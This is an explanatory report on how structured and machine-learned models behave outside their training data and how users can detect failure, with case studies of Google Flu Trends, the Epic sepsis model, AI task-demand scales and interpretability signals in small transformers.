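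*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tested how well models predict choices in domains they were not fitted to, where each domain is a separate collection of choices. It fitted each model in some domains, measured its error in another (the transfer error), and repeated this with different domains to see how much the error varied. The economic models transferred more reliably than two popular black-box algorithms.

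Within a single domain, however, the black boxes predicted better, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review of this research. The review adds that the economic model was better in only some transfers, those where the new domain used different lotteries and the models had to extrapolate. When the lotteries were the same and only the people differed, the black boxes had less trouble.

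The method also gives a range for the error in an unstudied domain. In the simplest case, an economist fits a model once and tests it in 19 other domains. If a twentieth domain is no different in kind, it has a one in 20 chance of having the largest error of the 20. The economist can therefore be 95% sure that the new error will be no larger than the largest seen so far.

The data again can't confirm the assumption that new domains are "no different in kind" from the old ones. The assumption is reasonable for another laboratory study with small prizes, but much less so for people choosing a pension, where the sums are large and the results arrive decades later. The paper has a version of the method for new domains that differ somewhat from the old ones, but someone still has to specify how large the difference might be.

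Lotteries also suit economic models unusually well, since economists have refined formulas for them for decades. The review mentions one result from outside the laboratory. In a 2019 study of payments to families who meet conditions set by the government, structural economic models gave better policy recommendations for new settings than black boxes did. The review says more evidence is needed to know how widely this holds.

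When data are scarce, an economist could use the formula as a prior for a network by training the network first on thousands of artificial choices generated from the formula, then on a few hundred real ones. The network would start with sensible values for a $200 prize and could still learn habits in people's choices that the formula doesn't capture. As with the distilled priors described earlier, further training could weaken the formula's influence. If that influence lasted, the network would also keep the formula's mistakes about large sums.

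### Predicting which tasks an AI system can do

A company that wants to use a language model for a new task needs to predict whether the model will succeed. An average score on a public test is a poor guide, because the new task may require different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes predicting success on each task from a readable list of what the task demands.

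*Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, explains how the method rates tasks. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each task and rates it from 0 to 5 on each of 18 written rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Researchers then compare the ratings with an AI system's past successes and failures to build a profile of its abilities.

One simple way to turn the ratings into a prediction is logistic regression. Suppose an AI system's log-odds of success are

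$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 6 - 1.0\,d_{\text{logic}} - 0.8\,d_{\text{quantity}}$$

where each d is a task's rating on one scale, and the numbers are invented. A task rated 2 for logic and 3 for quantitative reasoning has an 83% chance of success. One rated 4 and 5 has a 12% chance. A manager can see which demand lowers the prediction and may be able to change the task, for instance by giving the calculations to a spreadsheet.

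A black box instead predicts success directly from the text of the task, so it can use any pattern in the training tasks, including accidental ones. If the system did badly on a set of chemistry questions that all began with the same phrase, the black box might predict failure for an easy question that starts the same way. With demand ratings, the wording matters only if it affects a rating.

The scales also need less data for each new system, because the task ratings stay the same and researchers only have to estimate the new system's score on each scale. METR's time horizons are similar but use one scale, the time a task takes people ("Whether people find errors in assumptions they can see"). One scale is easier to extrapolate, but it treats an algebra task and a negotiation as equally difficult if each takes people an hour.

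This method is a hybrid, and errors in its learned part, GPT-4o, could go unnoticed. GPT-4o may misjudge the demands of problems it cannot solve itself. Anyone can check a rating against the rubric, but few people would check thousands. The ratings also stop at 5, so a hard task and a much harder one can get the same rating.

The model also assumes that its list of demands covers what matters. *Scales++* lists no scale for keeping a long project on track. If a week-long task consisted of easy steps, it would get low demand ratings and a high predicted chance of success, even for a system that loses track of its work after a day. A black box trained only on short tasks would probably make the same mistake, but the omission is easier to notice in *Scales++* because the list is short enough to read.

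### Type of model and amount of data

The table's entries for floods and lotteries come from measured comparisons, while those for epidemics and AI performance are inferred mainly from how the models work.

| Task | Structured and learned models | On familiar data | Outside it | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Water stores; LSTM | LSTM long ahead, now about level with the best structured model | LSTM good on many rare floods, hybrids better on the rarest | Peaks too low, while the networks largely agree |
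| Epidemics | SIR equations; trend models and networks | Many models fit the same counts | Either can miss a turn if behaviour changes | New counts, within weeks |
| Choices between lotteries | Utility formula; random forest | Black boxes ahead | Economic models ahead when the lotteries differ | Only when people in the new setting choose |
| AI performance | Scales of task demands; network that reads the task | Black box can use any pattern, including accidental ones | Scales carry over if they cover what the task needs | When someone grades the answers |

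The LSTM's ceiling comes from the type of model. More data raised the ceiling but didn't remove it, while a linear reservoir has no ceiling even if an engineer fits it to a single year. The random forest can't predict above the largest value in its data for the same kind of reason. SIR's usefulness for asking what a lockdown would do also comes from the type of model.

Much of the LSTM's lead in Frame's tests probably came from having more data, since it learned from 498 catchments and the Sacramento model from one at a time. When Xia gave a structured model and two LSTMs the same inputs on the same continents, they performed almost equally well in ordinary years. The older structured models therefore seem to have done worse partly because their equations were poor, rather than because people wrote them.

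For lotteries, the type and amount of data are harder to separate. The formula helps when prizes lie outside the range of the data, so an economist could remove much of its advantage by collecting choices with larger prizes. Hydrologists can't collect data on a flood larger than any on record, and epidemiologists can't yet collect data on how people will behave next month.

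## Noticing that a model in use has started to fail

When nobody can collect data on the conditions that matter most, a model's users need a way to notice when it starts to fail. Many checks work on any model, including one that nobody can read. Some compare new inputs or predictions with old ones and can give a warning immediately, while others work only once outcomes are known.

### Unfamiliar inputs

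A network's own confidence is a poor warning, because it can approach certainty far from the data ("How each kind of model behaves beyond its data"). Engineers can instead measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, which allows for correlations between facts:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here x is the new case, μ is the average training case, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. Suppose a model uses two blood-pressure readings with a correlation of 0.8. Then d² is 2.5 for a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both readings, and 22.5 for a patient who is 1.5 above on the first and 1.5 below on the second. Each of the second patient's readings is ordinary by itself, but if the readings follow a normal distribution, only about one patient in 77,000 has a combination at least this unusual.

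This kind of warning can help people whether or not they can read the model, as the apartment experiments showed (see "Whether people find errors in assumptions they can see"). But the check assumes that a model makes its mistakes on unfamiliar cases. It would miss a change in how hospitals treat asthma patients, because the patients' records on arrival would stay the same.

Distance can also miss a very strange input. Suppose a model uses 100 independent facts about a patient, and a software fault replaces each one with its average. The distance is then zero, as if the patient were familiar, although real patients have distances of about 10. Learned measures of familiarity have failed in a similar way. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probabilities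 to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on, so an alarm for improbable images would have missed the house numbers.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, try to turn distance into a guarantee:

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on old cases} + \rho L$$

where ρ is how far the inputs have moved as a group, and L limits how quickly the penalty for an error can change as the model's inputs change. The guarantee fails as stated. A model that gives every patient an 11% risk has an L of zero, so its error supposedly can't rise even if the hospital starts admitting only patients over 90. The proof overlooks the fact that patients' true risk also changes with the inputs. The paper is on firmer ground when it assumes that patients with the same inputs keep the same risk, and warns that new data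 without outcomes can't show how far this assumption is wrong.

### Disagreement and prediction intervals

Engineers can also train several networks from different starting weights and compare their predictions. If five networks give a patient risks of 9%, 10%, 10%, 11% and 12%, the starting weights make little difference. If they give 3%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 44%, the data are not enough to determine the risk. The predictions of the air-pollution networks described earlier also varied widely above their training range, so checking for disagreement would have detected the problem.

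The check relies on different networks making different errors. Networks fitted to the same pneumonia records would probably all underestimate the risk from asthma. Gallant and Wilson's river networks similarly agreed on forecasts that were too low.

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. Ensembles did best overall, but the stated probabilities became less reliable as the difference grew. Gallant and Wilson's 2026 result suggests this problem remains, at least for rivers.

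Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. An engineer takes n cases that she did not use for fitting and sorts the model's errors on them by size, ignoring whether each was too high or too low. For an interval that should contain the outcome at least 90% of the time, she picks the error in position

$$k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. She then adds this error to each new prediction and subtracts it to get the two ends of the interval.

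Suppose she has 19 days of river forecasts, so k is 18, and the 18th smallest error is 2.4 mm. If the model predicts a flow of 8 mm for tomorrow, the interval is 5.6 to 10.4 mm. As with the economists' 20 domains, the method assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If they are, tomorrow's error has an 18 in 20 chance of being at most 2.4 mm.

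This works even for a poor model, which gets wide intervals. But a record flood is not exchangeable with 19 ordinary days. If the network could not predict more than 60 mm, its highest possible interval for a 183 mm flood would be 57.6 to 62.4 mm, with no sign that anything was wrong. The 90% target is also an average over all days, so the intervals could miss the true value on most stormy days and still meet it.

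In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction that widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. It keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even when conditions change. However, it adjusts only after outcomes are known, so it doesn't catch the first bad forecasts.

### Tracking errors as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are known, people can compare them directly with the predictions, but how soon they notice a problem depends on which cases they group together. Suppose again that a model's advice raises asthma patients' death rate from the predicted 8% to 12%. If the hospital tracks these patients separately, deaths will exceed the prediction by three standard deviations after about 410 patients and 16 unnecessary deaths. If asthma patients make up 5% of all pneumonia patients and the hospital tracks only the overall death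 rate of 11%, reaching that threshold takes about 220,000 patients and 440 unnecessary deaths.

A readable model can help someone choose the groups. The asthma graph in Caruana's model would give a hospital a reason to count asthma patients separately, even if nobody was sure the graph was wrong.

Outcomes can mislead when people act on predictions. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert looks like a false alarm. Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful, as with a 30-year loan.

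### Checks that need a written structure

Some structured models allow further checks because their parts have meanings. For example, a forecaster can check whether a flood model conserves water. Suppose its output for a month shows 100 mm of rain, 40 mm of river flow, 30 mm of evaporation and 10 mm added to its stores. That leaves 20 mm unaccounted for, so the forecaster knows there is an error before anyone measures the river. She could not do this sum for a network that outputs only river flow. The check misses any error that leaves the total unchanged. In the SIR equations for an epidemic, for example, the susceptible, infected and recovered groups always add up to the population, even if the transmission rate is wrong.

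A drifting parameter can show what has changed. In the earlier example, where contacts fell by 40% with 1,600 people infected, a forecaster who expected 3,200 infections a week later would see only about 1,380. Anyone tracking a black box's errors would notice this too, but an epidemiologist can refit the transmission rate β and see that it has fallen. If half of the cases had gone unreported instead, the count would have stayed at 1,600 for a week and then started doubling again, and β would have returned to its old value. The second week's count therefore helps her tell a change in behaviour from a change in testing. If she refits β every week and checks only how well the curve matches past counts, she may miss both changes, because a varying β can fit almost any counts.

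An analyst can also check whether the data conflict with a stated prior. For one parameter, a simple measure is

$$z = \frac{\text{estimate from data} - \text{prior mean}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{prior}}^2 + s_{\text{data}}^2}}$$

where the two s terms are the standard deviations of the prior and of the estimate. Suppose doctors expect asthma to add 0.5 to the log-odds of death, give or take 0.3, while the records give −0.3, give or take 0.1. Then z is −2.5, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 90 times. Without this check, Bayes' rule would combine the two into about −0.22, and asthma would still look protective.

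This check could have exposed the asthma error before anyone used the model, but only if someone had stated a definite belief about asthma. With a prior standard deviation of 10, z would be only −0.08, too small to flag the error. The check also can't show whether the doctors or the records are wrong, so someone still has to find out that the asthma patients received intensive care.

### Google Flu Trends

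Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu activity from searches. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, describe how a program tested the 50 million most common queries against records of visits to doctors for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that matched best. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, the model then related the log-odds of such a visit to the log-odds of a flu-related search:

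$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = a + b\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where v is the share of visits, s is the share of searches, and a and b are fitted numbers.

Google's estimates came out a week or two before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They accounted for 91% of the variation in the national figures over the years used for fitting (an R² of 0.91), but the R² fell to 0.64 in later use. The table compares the highest weekly share of visits in three outbreaks with Google's estimate.

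| Outbreak in the United States | Model in use | Peak in CDC figures | Peak in Google's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu, spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| H1N1 flu, autumn 2009 | Updated | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Seasonal flu, 2012–13 | Updated | 6.1% | 10.6% |

In spring 2009, the original Google Flu Trends model detected only about 3% of the illness above the usual seasonal level. Google then refitted it using data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. The new version did fairly well that autumn, but in 2012–13 its estimated peak was 74% too high. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the peak was also three weeks late. Google adjusted the model again and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

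Comparison with the CDC's figures exposed both failures. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google and CDC staff, made the same comparison for 2009. Within the 2012–13 season, the R² was still 0.90 because the estimates and the official figures rose and fell together, so someone who checked only the correlation would have found little wrong. The errors were clearer in the ratio of estimated to recorded illness above the usual level, which was 0.74 in autumn 2009 and 2.68 in 2012–13.

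In 2012, Google's flu estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the CDC's figures did, and about three months before the CDC's figures peaked. A health office that compared the two each week could probably have suspected a problem earlier, during the autumn.

A readable model would probably not have helped much. Google kept the model proprietary. If it had published the list of queries, doctors could have objected to any that merely tend to rise in winter, which might have exposed the model's weakness to a spring outbreak. But the formula was short, and its main assumption was easy to state: a given level of illness always leads to the same share of searches. *Social media* attributes the later overestimates partly to news coverage, which led people to search for flu. A reader could have foreseen that risk, but the office would still have needed figures from doctors to find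 out when the error happened and how large it was.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software, released a model that rates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

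*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

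Much of the gap came from how Epic defined the outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic disputed the study and, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, argued that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms.

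Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids or certain tests as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
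| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so in the last row a flagged patient was no more likely than average to have it. Some of the fall may have occurred because the method used only the highest score from each stay, and many patients with sepsis had only a few hours of scores before doctors acted. Even so, much of the model's apparent skill came from information that doctors had already acted on.

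Publishing the Epic model could have exposed part of this sooner. It was a form of logistic regression with fixed weights, so people could have read it. A doctor who saw that it used antibiotics as an input might have asked, without data from 38,455 hospital stays, what use an alert would be after she had prescribed them. She would still have needed a description of the training data to learn about the billing codes, and she could not have calculated the AUROC of 0.63 from the weights alone.

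Nurses noticed another problem without seeing the model or measuring its accuracy. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. Counting alerts takes little work and requires no outcome data, but it didn't show why alerts had increased. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the extra alerts may have been correct.

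The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, uses boosted trees, which are harder to read than logistic regression. Hospitals also adjust it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in four hospital systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and its performance fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Better outcome definitions and local data probably explain more of the improvement than the type of model.

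The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The test may also overstate the model's performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

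### Warnings from inside a network

Engineers can record every number inside a network, so they might find signs there of how it will behave in new conditions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

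- the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets
- the brackets are also properly nested, so that no bracket closes before one has opened

For instance, `(())` satisfies both rules and `(()` satisfies neither. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. All the networks had been at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new ones, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 classified the new strings mainly by their first bracket, a shortcut that would have failed on the training data. A held-out test could not have revealed these differences.

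The researchers looked for a warning sign in the attention heads, components that give more weight to some symbols than to others. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions, even on familiar strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

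For held-out networks, the presence of such a head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85. The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, predicted it better, at 0.95. But when the held-out networks had a combination of settings missing from the others, the settings were almost useless (0.54), while the heads still achieved 0.73. Looking inside a network was therefore most useful when engineers had no experience with its design.

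A useful sign of whether a model will follow a rule need not be part of the mechanism for following it. When Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, many networks with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely. The heads had been interfering with the rule, even though they helped predict whether a network would follow it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so an engineer who tested the heads only on familiar data would have thought them unimportant.

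This evidence comes from tiny networks and two artificial tasks, one of which was turning English statements into questions. The researchers knew the competing rules in advance and could train hundreds of networks to find out which signs went with which rule, but a hospital with one sepsis model can't do this and doesn't know the rules in advance.

For larger networks, researchers often use a dictionary, a second model that describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features, such as one that responds to legal language. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that these explanations become less faithful in new conditions, in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. The dictionary covers the directions in which activity varies on familiar data, but unfamiliar inputs can produce activity in other directions.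 In the simplest case, with one familiar direction and one new direction separated by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a share sin²θ of the new activity's squared size, which is a quarter at 30 degrees and three-quarters at 60.

In a small artificial network, the dictionary's errors grew steadily as the researchers moved the inputs away from the training data. Their repair realigns the dictionary using about 2,000 samples of the network's activity on new inputs, then refits it. Their main tests on language models compare repaired and unrepaired dictionaries on new data, so they measure how much the repair helps but not how much faithfulness had fallen. One measure is how much the network's output changes when researchers remove the features that the dictionary ranks highest. On prompts designed to cause false answers, the repair raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96 for GPT-2, a small language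 model from 2019, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

Engineers could use the angle between the two sets of directions as an alarm, since they can calculate it without knowing any outcomes. But it is an imperfect guide to whether an explanation is faithful. When Lim and colleagues aligned GPT-2's dictionary exactly without refitting it, the same measure fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The angle also depends only on the inputs and the network, so it would not change if a hospital began treating asthma patients differently.
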